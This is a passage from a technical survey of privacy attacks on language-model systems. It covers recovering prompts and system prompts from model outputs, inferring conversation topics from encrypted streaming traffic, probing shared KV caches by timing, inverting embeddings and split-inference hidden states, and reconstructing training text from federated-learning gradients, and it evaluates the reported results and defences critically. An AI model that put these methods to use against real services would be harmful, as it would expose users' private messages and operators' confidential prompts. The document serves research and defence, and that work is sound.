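Text-based attacks don't need probabilities, so they apply to more services. But they have a basic limit, because different prompts can produce the same answer. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce "2", so no inverse model can determine from that answer which one the user typed.

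This method reuses the target model as part of the inverse model. A small trained encoder turns the answer into vectors, and the target model, with its weights frozen, generates a prompt from them. The attacker needs only text from the service, but must also have the target's weights. This is realistic when a web service is built on an open model, because the attacker can download the same model and practise on it, but not when the service's weights are secret.

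Ye and colleagues also consider a model whose layers are split across a chain of computers, with the attacker at the last one. But that computer receives hidden states as well as producing the answer, and inverting the hidden states would probably work better than inverting the answer.

They trained on 15,000 prompts from each of eight datasets, with four answers per prompt, and tested on 500 more from each. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, they recovered 10.4% of user prompts exactly from a single answer, compared with 4.0% for Output2prompt. For system prompts, they combined the answers to eight different queries and recovered two of 500 exactly (0.4%). Yet GPT-4o, when asked to judge the recovered system prompts, scored them 94.2 out of 100. The attack evidently recovers what a system prompt tells the model to do, though rarely its exact wording, and those instructions may be all a competitor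 needs to imitate a product. GPT-3.5 wrote these system prompts from descriptions of real applications, so they may be more predictable than the ones companies write.

Performance on unfamiliar prompts varied with the target model. When the researchers applied their encoder to Llama 2 13B without retraining, it scored 40 BLEU on familiar kinds of prompt and 30 on the Anthropic conversations. On Qwen2 7B, it scored 27 and 11. After seeing four examples of answers and their prompts, GPT-4o did about as well on the conversations as the trained attack on Llama 2 13B, so a specialised inverse model may offer little advantage on text unlike its training data.

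In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) removed the need for the target's weights. Their inverse model predicts the previous token instead of the next one. To train it, they start the target model from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, let it write up to 256 tokens, and reverse the result. One pass through the vocabulary produces about 38 million tokens of training text. They then fine-tune the inverse model on 400 real user prompts paired with the target's answers. To recover the prompt behind a new answer, they feed the answer to the inverse model in reverse, and it continues backwards into the prompt.

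They tested their method on 100 prompts to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. They report an "exact match" of 64.8, against 25.4 for Output2prompt. This is probably not the percentage of prompts recovered in full, which would be a whole number for 100 prompts. Their token F1 also appears to depend on word order, unlike the usual version. They give Output2prompt an F1 of 21 and a ROUGE-L of 70, and an F1 that ignored order could hardly be lower than ROUGE-L. Output2prompt is slightly ahead on ROUGE-L, at 70 to 67. The new method seems better at putting tokens in exactly the right positions, but the evidence that it recovers more of the prompt is mixed.

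It also transfers badly. BLEU fell from 63 to 26 when Suhail and colleagues fine-tuned and tested on different sets of prompts, and to 17 when the answers came from Llama 2 7B Chat.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper on an encrypted connection can't read the answer but can see when each message arrives and how large it is. Standard web encryption (TLS) adds a roughly constant number of bytes to each message, so the encrypted size reveals the original size. Many services stream their answers a token at a time so that users can start reading sooner. If each token travels in its own message, the message sizes reveal the length of every token. In 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct parts of chatbots' answers.

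*Whisper Leak*, by Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025), addresses the easier task of detecting a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from message sizes and timings, and tested them on wordings not used in training.

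The main score averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier gets 100% and random guessing gets about 50%. The attack scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. It scored lower, between 71% and 84%, on Amazon's Nova and Google's Gemini models, possibly because some of them send many tokens in each message.

Almost half of the conversations in this test were about money laundering, whereas hardly any would be in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a case with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. They found that for 17 models, an attacker could identify 5–20% of these conversations with 100% precision.

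The data can't support that much confidence. For several models, the projected precision drops straight from 100% to 10.5% as recall rises to 50%. One false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations would produce exactly this drop, so "100%" seems to mean no false alarms in a sample of about that size. If the true rate were one false alarm per 10,000 conversations, a sample that size would usually contain none. At 20% recall, that rate would produce five false alarms for every correct detection. McDonald and Bar Or say the projections should be read conservatively. They also point out that an attacker could do better than they did by collecting more training data or watching the same person over many conversations.

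The researchers notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while several other providers declined to act or never replied. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's public account of the work, explains that OpenAI and Azure add random text of varying length to each streamed message, which hides the token's length. Mistral's fix has a similar effect.

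In a test on GPT-4o mini running on Azure, the padding lowered the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining attack impractical. An attack can score this high and still be impractical if the topic is rare. In the main test, a model with a score of 93.4% had a projected precision of 2.3% at 10% recall, or more than 40 false alarms for each correct detection. The padding gives less reassurance if the topic is common or the eavesdropper already suspects a particular person.

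In a later benchmark with broader categories, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sorted encrypted conversations into six types of request, such as summarising, coding and mathematical reasoning. They were right 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. In 97.7% of cases, they also identified which of ten models had produced the traffic. The attacker had the advantage of knowing that every conversation belonged to one of the six types. The researchers also ran the open models on their own server and used only ten prompts for each type.

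### From the topic to the words

An attacker who learns only the topic of a prompt can endanger the user, for instance a dissident asking about protests. Getting closer to the prompt's text, which contains far more information, requires a different method.

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover both the prompt and the answer from encrypted traffic. The attacker first uses the victim's application as an ordinary customer would, and builds a database of conversations and the traffic each one produced. Given a victim's traffic, the attack classifies the topic and looks up the conversations with the most similar traffic. A language model then writes an answer that fits both these examples and the sizes observed in the victim's traffic. Another model guesses the prompt and revises its guess over several rounds.

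Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 95% on medical and legal applications built on models such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, and say they recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. Only one of the seven kinds of deployment they examined had full defences against traffic analysis.

NetEcho counts an attempt as a success if the recovered text has at least 50% semantic similarity to the original, but similarity scores tend to be high even for inaccurate guesses. In the tests by Morris and colleagues, guesses from GPT-3.5 with a BLEU score of 4 still had a similarity of 78%. If NetEcho's measure behaves the same way, a guess could count as a success with the right illness but the wrong patient, drug and dose. Many conversations also produce identical traffic, in which case the language model has to fill in typical details. The attack clearly recovers more than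 the topic, but its success rate doesn't show how often it gets the private details right.

### What a shared cache reveals

Other customers of the same service may be able to recover the exact words of a user's prompt from response times. Before a model starts its answer, it processes the whole prompt and, for each token, computes a set of vectors that the attention mechanism uses later. Services store these vectors in a KV cache. If a later request starts with the same text, the service reuses the stored vectors instead of recomputing them.

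A cache hit shortens the time to first token, which *Mirage* (2026) defines as the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. If all customers share one cache, an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send that text, and time the response. A quick response suggests that somebody recently sent the same text.

The attacker can then extend the guess a little at a time, which greatly shortens the search. Suppose a prompt contains a nine-digit account number, each digit is one token, and the cache matches token by token. Guessing the whole number at once could take a billion attempts, but guessing one digit at a time takes at most 90.

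This attack only works if the attacker already knows everything that comes before the secret, because the cache matches text from the beginning, so forms and templates are the most exposed. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes a customer-support application in which the attacker uses a language model to propose candidates for the private fields in a known kind of prompt. The attack recovered hidden information from up to 52.5% of the prompts that contained secrets. A free-form personal message would be much harder to attack, since the attacker would first have to guess its opening words.

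*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that three earlier attacks, PromptPeek, EarlyBird and InputSnatch, reconstructed prompts with a 100% success rate. It attributes all three to the same design fault, in which the service looks up stored text by its tokens alone, without checking who sent it.

Most providers now keep separate caches for separate accounts or organisations. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested one model each at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that connected directly. But many customers connect through OpenRouter, a gateway that sends requests to providers under its own credentials, so all these customers look like one organisation to the provider.

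Fahey found that different users shared a cache at all three providers when requests went through OpenRouter's default setup. At Fireworks, responses averaged 0.428 seconds without a cache match and 0.386 seconds with one, a difference detectable over 250 pairs of requests. Timing at Groq was too noisy, but its responses included the number of tokens read from the cache, which showed a match every time. OpenAI's token counts showed a match in 4.8% of requests. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own provider credentials.

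Fahey used long random prompts and a simulated victim, and the test probes already contained the first 95% of the victim's text. The experiment shows that the caches were shared, but not how easily an attacker could use them to reconstruct a real user's prompt. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but Fahey heard nothing more after granting access.

*Where the Savings Go* (2026) shows that when customers share a cache, hiding the delay on the attacker's own guess does not prevent the attack. When a guess matches the cache, the service does less work, so other requests waiting in the same queue also start sooner. An attacker with a few ordinary accounts can send the guess from one and time unrelated requests from the others. The attack mainly requires that no other customer's request arrive during the short measurement window, so it should be easier when the service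 is quiet.

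## Recovering text from embeddings and hidden states

Some systems store or send vectors instead of text, on the assumption that nobody can read them. A hospital might give a search provider only the vectors of its documents, and in split inference a phone sends a server only hidden states. Attackers can often turn both back into text, but how much they recover depends on the kind of vector and on what else they have access to.

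### Passage embeddings in search databases

Search services use embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector of fixed length. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for example, produces vectors of 1,536 numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The service embeds a user's question and fetches the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's vector, often so that a language model can use them in its answer.

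*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, which reconstructs text from its embedding by repeatedly correcting a guess. The attacker needs the stolen embedding and the ability to query the model that produced it. A trained model, the inverter, writes a first guess from the stolen embedding. The attacker then embeds this guess. A second trained model, the corrector, writes a better guess using the first guess, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. The attacker repeats the cycle until the guess's embedding stops getting closer to the stolen one. At its best, the method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

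Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, retrained Vec2Text for two commercial embedding models and for GTR-base, an older open model that the original study attacked. They tested each model on 800 texts of every kind, all 60–80 characters long, with up to five rounds of correction. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

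| Text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

These rates don't show that newer embedding models are safer, even though they are well below 92%. OpenAI's model leaked more than GTR-base on every kind of text. The attack used a narrower search than the one behind the 92% figure, and the test texts came from different sources than the training data.

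Elaasar and Lopes picked the health questions, which are not medical records, from a public collection of prompts using keywords such as "symptom". They note that many of the questions may share stock openings that are easy to guess. They didn't test what the attack would produce without the right vector, or score names and numbers separately.

### Inversion without a trained inverter

Vec2Text needs a new inverter and corrector for each embedding model. Training them for OpenAI's model took Elaasar and Lopes about 61 hours on five GPUs. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) avoids this retraining with its ZSinvert method. An ordinary language model proposes 30 next tokens for each of up to 30 partial sentences. The attacker embeds all the extended sentences, keeps the 30 whose vectors are closest to the stolen vector, and moves to the next token. The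 best full sentence then becomes the starting point for another search, in which the language model writes sentences similar to it. A small correction model tidies the wording. It takes ten minutes to train, and the same one works for every embedding model.

ZSinvert reconstructed 32-token web passages from the embeddings of four models with a token F1 of 50–60, taking 90 seconds per vector on one GPU. It recovers the content better than the wording. In one example, the reconstruction of a passage about the cost of removing a 45-foot tree kept the height and the $450 price but rearranged the sentence.

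ZSinvert needs no training, but with these settings it embeds up to 900 candidates per token, or more than 250,000 over a full attack on one passage. The original Vec2Text used 5 million queries for training but needs only one per correction after that. If each query costs money, Vec2Text becomes cheaper after roughly 20 passages, so ZSinvert suits an attacker who wants a few particular documents more than one who has stolen a whole database.

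Other methods reduce the number of leaked samples an attacker needs. *ALGEN* (2025) needs only a few, whereas earlier attacks needed 100,000 or more. It trains a text generator on the attacker's own embedding model, then learns a linear map from the victim's vectors to the attacker's. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), Zero2Text (2026) needs no leaked samples. It adjusts a similar map during the attack by querying the victim's embedding model.

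Zhang and colleagues also ran ZSinvert on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and reported that 82–92% of the reconstructions leaked information. GPT-4 judged whether each reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original, which is a lenient test because recovering the topic would be enough to pass. Some reconstructions did reveal specifics, such as a promotion to "MD".

### Protecting stored embeddings

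The simplest defence adds random noise to each stored vector. In the ZSinvert tests, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per number barely changed the search results or the attack's success. At 0.1, the attack's F1 fell to 30–38, but search stopped working. An attacker can also prepare for noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trains one model to clean noisy vectors and another to invert the cleaned ones.

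Another proposed defence is to multiply every vector by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling each vector to length 1. The paper proposes storing vectors of generated queries instead of document vectors. An attacker who inverts one would get a query rather than the document's wording, though a query about a rare disease could still reveal a diagnosis.

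Deleting a document may not remove the risk that its text will be recovered. Some databases only mark the document's vector as deleted, and *Ghost Vectors* (2026) found that such vectors can still be reconstructed.

### Why different prompts give different hidden states

A language model produces a hidden state for every token, so hidden states give an attacker more information than a single passage vector. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that standard language models are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts give different hidden states, even at the last token alone.

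The proof treats the squared distance between the last-token states of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of weights for which the two prompts give different states, so the function can't be zero everywhere. Training starts from weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, which have zero probability of landing exactly on a set with no volume. They also prove that gradient descent has zero probability of moving the weights onto that set in a finite number of steps. Since there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the probability that any two of them share a last-token state is also zero.

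"Almost surely" therefore refers to the random choice of starting weights, not to how often an attack succeeds. Exceptions are possible, for example if someone deliberately gives two tokens the same embedding.

The proof also assumes exact numbers, whereas computers round them. At 16 bits per number, a last-token state in Llama 3.1 405B has 262,144 bits, enough to give every possible sequence of about 15,400 tokens its own state. The model accepts much longer prompts, so some possible prompts must share a rounded state. Most of those would be gibberish, however, and real prompts seem to have distinct states. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on each of several models and found no pair with the same last-token state.

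### Recovering the prompt one token at a time

The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt from the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer. Each state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the attacker can recover the tokens in order. The attacker runs candidates for the first token through the model until one produces the matching state, then keeps that token in place and tries candidates for the second, and so on. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token prompt takes at most a million trials, because the attacker guesses one token at a time.

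SIPIT also uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 small without error, taking 28 seconds on average, compared with 65 minutes when it tried candidates in random order. It also recovered 10-token prompts perfectly from compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

To test each candidate, the attacker must compute its hidden state and compare it with the stolen one. This requires the weights of the embedding matrix and of every layer up to the one that leaked.

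### Information that is present but hard to recover

The theorem shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that recovering it is feasible. A particular attacker may lack the weights, the full set of states or the computing power.

The last token's hidden state almost surely identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to recover prompts from this state, on a budget of about 24 hours on an H100 GPU. For small Llama and Qwen models, the decoders recovered about 35% of tokens from 16-token passages but only 5–6% from 512-token passages, where even a small model with untrained weights gave 4.7%.

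Badger's results are consistent with the theorem, because two states can differ by too little for a practical decoder to learn to tell them apart. The results don't show that the text is safe, since a better attack might recover more. Badger found similarly low recovery from small models trained for search, which suggests that Vec2Text's success on 32-token passages may not extend to passages of several hundred tokens.

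### What the server can recover in split inference

Split inference gives the server a much better starting point for recovering text. The server receives a state for every token, and if the model is public, it can download the layers that run on the user's device.

ActInv, an attack by Fan, Wang and colleagues, recovers all the tokens at once, starting with a random token embedding at each position. The attacker runs these embeddings through the client's layers and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the states the server received. After 2,000 adjustments, the attacker replaces each embedding with that of the nearest real token.

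The experiments covered six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, and four Falcon3 models, with 1 to 10 billion. The first five layers ran on the client. Recall was above 98% for every Qwen3 model. On Qwen3-8B, the attack took about seven minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card, which is slow for mass surveillance but fast enough to read one person's messages.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used GPT-2 small's weights to recover short prompts from the last of the model's twelve layers. With their standard settings, they recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and a wider search raised this to 97.5%. SIPIT was much faster and recovered all 100 prompts they tried it on.

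Their study also found that the tokens the attack most often got wrong included "the", "and", "of" and commas, while names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover. They suggest that common words have embeddings close to many others, so a small error is enough to select the wrong one. They mainly report error counts rather than error rates, so some of this pattern may just reflect how often common words occur. If the pattern holds for larger models, average recall understates the risk to names and account numbers.

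The attacker can also check the recovered text by running it through the model. In tests, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger when the text contained a mistake than when it was exact. Someone extracting training data from a chatbot usually can't check the text this way.

### Deeper splits and secret layers

Running more layers on the client usually lowers recovery, but the size of the drop varies widely between studies. The simple decoder in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* recovered 59% of tokens from a two-layer split, far less than ActInv did. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) tested a search that matches candidate tokens to the observed states.

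| Attack and model | Client layers | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| ActInv on Qwen3-0.6B, with half of the numbers in each state set to zero | 2, 5, 7 | 99%, 86%, 70% |
| Candidate search on GPT-2 | 3, 6 | 97%, 94% |
| Simple decoder on Mistral 7B | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 59%, 44%, 45%, 35% |

The figures for the simple decoder come from 221 test samples and varied by about 10 percentage points between runs, so the difference between four and six layers is not meaningful. The decoder trained on about 880 examples and decoded each token without using the words around it. A stronger attack would probably recover more, so 59% is a lower bound on the leak.

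Deeper layers seem to protect text mainly by making the search for it harder. SIPIT took only slightly longer to recover text from GPT-2's last layers than from its first, which suggests that the later layers still retain the text.

In the Mistral system, each extra local layer adds about 3 milliseconds to the roughly 120 that a token already takes. According to the paper's estimate, ten local layers, five at each end of the model, would reduce speed by 10–15%. Eight at each end would put half the model on the user's machine, which would remove much of the reason for using a server.

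The operator could keep the local layers of a public model from the server only by fine-tuning them and keeping the new weights secret, but the paper didn't test whether this works. Politis and Pappas found some evidence that it might not. They fine-tuned GPT-2, then attacked it using either the fine-tuned client layers or the original public ones. At a six-layer split, the attacker recovered 94.8% of tokens with the fine-tuned layers and 94.2% with the public ones. The fine-tuning was light and used a small dataset, and heavier changes might hide more.

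The token recovery rate can also make the attack look more complete than it is. The attacker recovered 94.2% of tokens but only 13.7% of the 32-token documents in full, close to the 15% expected if errors fell at random. When the two sides train the model together, the gradients the server returns raise full recovery to 37.8%.

### Noise, compression and mixing

ActInv tolerates a good deal of noise. On Qwen3-0.6B, recall on general questions was still 87% at the second-highest noise level. The highest level reduced it to 3%, but also made the server's answers useless. Setting 70% of the numbers in each state to zero left recall at 61%.

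PriPert, a defence by Fan, Wang and colleagues, chooses which numbers to remove to maximise the reconstruction error. When it removed the same share of numbers, 70%, it lowered recall to 15%, and they report only a small loss in answer quality. They argue that ActInv already adapts to this defence because cosine distance ignores zeros, but this is only partly true. The zeros add nothing to the product of the two vectors, but the attacker's candidate still scores worse if it has large values in those positions, so the attack moves towards the wrong target. An attacker could avoid this by comparing only the remaining positions, and it is unknown how well PriPert would protect against that attack.

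Compressing hidden states has mixed results as a defense. When Politis and Pappas shortened GPT-2's states from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256, an attack that accounted for the compression still recovered 19–69% of tokens on average, depending on how deep in the model the split was.

Another defence, secret mixup, blends each state with one from an earlier batch. Against it, the attack still recovered 83–91% of tokens and 48–66% of names, although it recovered at most 1.5% of documents in full. The defence also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 27–32%.

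In *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (2026), Politis and Pappas re-examined several earlier experiments on split training. One defence rotated the hidden states with a secret matrix, which protected them from eavesdroppers. But the server held the key to undo the rotation, so anyone who broke into the server could undo it too. Another experiment appeared to show that a defence resisted reconstruction, but it had compared each state with the next token instead of the state's own token, so the low score was not evidence that the text was safe.

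Encrypted computation and secure hardware aim to keep readable states from the server altogether, at a further cost in speed.

### Stored attention caches

When customers share a KV cache, response times expose text, but someone who obtains the cache itself may recover much more. The model computes the cached vectors from its hidden states at every layer. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a leaked cache as a natural setting for SIPIT, but they tested SIPIT only on hidden states.

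The first layer of the cache should be the easiest to invert. In a typical model, each token's vectors in that layer depend only on the token and its position, because attention hasn't yet mixed in earlier text. An attacker with the weights could compute these vectors for the whole vocabulary and look up each token separately.

A cache also lasts longer than a message in transit. In the Mistral system, the server stores the cache for the layers it runs and deletes it after five minutes of inactivity. Until then, an intruder could copy the vectors for a whole conversation without having intercepted any of its messages.

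## How gradients reveal the text they were computed from

In federated fine-tuning, participants keep their text and send the server only gradients or model updates, but an attacker can sometimes use these to recover the text word for word.

Suppose a participant receives a model with weights θ and computes the gradient of its loss on a private batch of examples, *B*:

g = ∇L(θ; B)

Gradient leakage is the recovery of some or all of *B* from *g* and θ. The usual attacker is an honest-but-curious server, which knows θ because it sent out the model, and which receives *g* as part of the protocol. (A malicious server could also alter the model to make *g* reveal more.)

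Model inversion starts from a finished model or its outputs, so an attacker can extract training text only if the model memorised it. A gradient comes from one training step on a small batch, so the attacker knows that the participant used the recovered text in the current round, and the model doesn't need to have memorised it. Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, note that extraction recovers a small subset of a large training set, while an attack on gradients can target every batch. The attacker can also check a guess by computing its gradient with the same weights and comparing it with the observed gradient *g*.

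### Searching for text with the same gradient

Suppose the correct next word in Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example is "all". An attacker who guesses "that" and computes the gradient for the scores gets two of the four numbers wrong by 1. The squared distance from the real gradient is therefore 2, so the attacker can tell that the guess is wrong. A guess of "all" gives a distance of zero.

Nobody could test every possible sentence this way, so Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, replaced guessing with a gradual search. The attacker starts with a random "dummy" embedding at each position and random dummy labels, a label being the answer the model should have given. The attacker computes the gradient that the model would produce for this dummy data, measures its distance from the real gradient, and adjusts the dummy data to reduce the distance. In symbols, the attacker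 looks for the embeddings *x′* and labels *y′* that minimise

‖∇L(θ; x′, y′) − g‖²

The model's weights stay fixed during the search. When the search ends, the attacker replaces each dummy embedding with the nearest one in the embedding matrix and looks up its token. ActInv later applied the same kind of search to hidden states.

The gradient contains more than enough numbers to determine a sentence. The smallest GPT-2 has about 117 million parameters, and its gradient has one number for each, while the embeddings of a 20-token sentence have only 15,360. The hard part is the search, which can get stuck on dummy data that is wrong but fits the gradient better than any similar data.

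Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the attack on BERT, a model that learns to fill in masked words, using three sentences from a conference website. Each search started from gibberish and came close to the original sentence within 30 rounds. They gave no success rate for text. When Gupta and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2, it recovered a sentence only if the search started from a version with one or two words wrong.

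Batches make the search even harder. A batch's gradient doesn't depend on the order of its examples, so eight sentences have 40,320 equally good arrangements. Zhu and colleagues suspected that having so many solutions slows the search, and they got better results on images by adjusting one example at a time.

The attacker can work out some of the answer without searching. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that gradients reveal the correct labels for any model trained with the usual loss. In the four-word example, the correct word is the only one with a negative number, because it is the only one whose probability has 1 subtracted from it. The same pattern appears in the gradient of a real model's last layer when the model trains on a single label. In next-token training, the labels are the private text itself, although the gradient for a long passage mixes many of them together.

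### Why text was harder than images

Text is harder to recover than images because a small error in an embedding can make a different token the nearest one, which puts an unrelated word in the sentence, while a small error in a pixel barely changes its colour. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021) add in *TAG* that each position in a text has more possible values than a pixel does, and that the sensitive part may be a single name, time or place, which must be recovered exactly. Most entries in a trained model's gradient are close to zero, and the few large ones dominate a squared distance, so their attack also counts the absolute differences and gives more weight to the layers nearest the input. In *LAMP*, Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022) add a language model to score how natural the text is. Their attack alternates between adjusting the embeddings and rearranging the tokens, and keeps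 a rearrangement if it improves a combined score for gradient distance and fluency. For example, "weather is nice" and "nice weather is" might fit the gradient about equally well, but the language model gives the first a better fluency score.

Balunović and colleagues compared the three methods on BERT with one sentence per batch. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the recovered text shares with the original, and ROUGE-2 measures how many pairs of neighbouring words they share. Both scores are out of 100.

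| Attack | Sentences of 5–9 words: ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Film reviews of 14–27 words: ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Leakage from Gradients | 59.3 | 7.7 | 38.6 | 1.4 |
| TAG | 78.9 | 10.2 | 60.3 | 3.5 |
| LAMP | 89.6 | 51.9 | 64.7 | 16.3 |

LAMP's main advantage is in recovering word order. Without the language model, its ROUGE-2 score, which measures matching word pairs, fell from 52 to 27 on the short sentences. Even with the language model, LAMP recovered few of the word pairs in the longer reviews, even though the test gave the attacker the length and label of each sentence. With four reviews in the batch, its ROUGE-2 score was about 4.

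### What the embedding matrix reveals

FILM, the attack by Gupta and colleagues, begins with the gradient of the embedding matrix, which can directly show which tokens the batch contained. It doesn't work by matching the gradient.

For each batch, the model uses only the rows of the embedding matrix that correspond to the batch's tokens. If the matrix is used only for this lookup, changing any other row would leave the loss unchanged, so the gradient of every other row is exactly zero. An attacker can therefore identify the tokens in the batch from the rows with nonzero gradients. For the message about Nadia's biopsy, these tokens would include "Nadia", "biopsy" and "positive". They don't show word order or how often each token occurred, but they expose the patient's name and a good part of the message's meaning.

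FILM then uses the language model to arrange the tokens into likely sentences, and improves the best one by rearranging its words and phrases. It recovered large parts of sentences from batches of up to 128, but it can also fill gaps with plausible but invented text. In one test, it reconstructed a sentence about the dismissal of Enron's finance chief from a batch of 16 sentences and again from a batch of 128. In the first reconstruction, partnerships had cost the company $35 million, and in the second, more than $1 billion. At least one of these figures is wrong, although both sentences read well.

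FILM also benefits from memorisation. On Wikipedia sentences, its average ROUGE-L was 0.41 with the original GPT-2 and 0.53 after the model had trained on the dataset. The attack therefore uses both the current batch's gradient and what the model retained from earlier batches.

How plainly the embedding matrix reveals the tokens depends on the model's design. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes untied models from tied ones. An untied model, such as Pythia, uses one matrix to read tokens and another to score the next token. A tied model, such as GPT-2 or Gemma, uses the same matrix for both. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so scoring adds a gradient to every row of the shared matrix and hides which tokens the model read.

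Shrikanth and colleagues used the gradient of an untied Pythia model, computed on 2,048 tokens, to identify 866 of the 921 distinct tokens with no false positives. Some of the missing tokens may have occurred only at the end of a sentence, where the model predicts them but doesn't receive them as input. For the tied GPT-2, they selected the 4,096 embedding rows with the largest gradients and found 875 of 906 distinct tokens, but almost four-fifths of the rows were for tokens that weren't in the text.

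Gupta and colleagues reported perfect token recovery from GPT-2, even though GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read input tokens and to score output tokens. Their result is hard to reconcile with this sharing unless their setup kept the gradients from the two uses separate.

They also proposed freezing the embedding matrix as a defence, so that participants send no gradient for it. This blocks FILM's first step and does little harm to performance if the model is already trained. On Wikipedia text, GPT-2's perplexity rose only from 11.40 to 11.48. But participants still send gradients for the attention layers, and an attacker can find the tokens from those too.

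### The algebra behind exact recovery

An attention layer begins by multiplying its inputs by matrices of weights. Write one of these multiplications as

Y = XW

where *X* has one row for each token in the batch and *W* holds the weights. If the weight in row *j* and column *k* of *W* rises slightly, the output for token *i* in column *k* rises in proportion to X_ij. Adding up the effect on the loss over all tokens gives

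∂L/∂W_jk = Σ_i X_ij · ∂L/∂Y_ik

or, for the whole matrix,

∂L/∂W = Xᵀ · ∂L/∂Y

The last factor, the upstream gradient, measures how the loss would change with each of the layer's outputs. The attacker sees only the product on the left, not the factors on the right. But each column of the product is a weighted sum of the rows of *X*, so it lies in their span, the set of all weighted sums of those rows.

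Take a model with a hidden dimension of 3 and a batch of two tokens, with embeddings a = (1, 0, 1) and b = (0, 1, 1). Let their upstream gradients be (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The weight gradient is then

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The first column is 2a + b, the second is b and the third is a. In every column, the third entry equals the sum of the first two, so all three columns lie on the same plane through the origin. An attacker can find this rule from the gradient alone and check the embedding of every token in the vocabulary against it. Both a and b pass, but a token with the embedding (1, 1, 0) fails because 1 + 1 is not 0.

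The test stops working if the batch contains too many tokens. If (1, 1, 0) is also in the batch and has an independent upstream gradient, the three embeddings span the whole three-dimensional space, so every vector passes and the attacker learns nothing from the test.

The test can also fail if the upstream gradients are linearly dependent. If they were (2, 0, 1) and (4, 0, 2), every column would be a multiple of a + 2b, which is (1, 2, 3). The span would shrink to a line that contains neither a nor b, so the test would reject both real tokens.

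A token that isn't in the batch could pass if its embedding happened to lie on the plane, as (1, 1, 2) does. This is easy to arrange with small whole numbers in three dimensions. For random vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, the probability of this happening is zero as long as the span doesn't fill the space.

### From tokens to sentences

In *DAGER*, Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) used this test to build an attack. They proved that the columns of the weight gradient span the same space as the layer's inputs if the batch has fewer tokens in total than the hidden dimension and the upstream gradients are independent. They say the second condition holds in practice. The attacker also needs a finite list of candidates, which the vocabulary provides. The attack doesn't use the embedding matrix's gradient, so freezing that matrix doesn't stop it. It also doesn't need the labels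 or a language model to judge which text is plausible.

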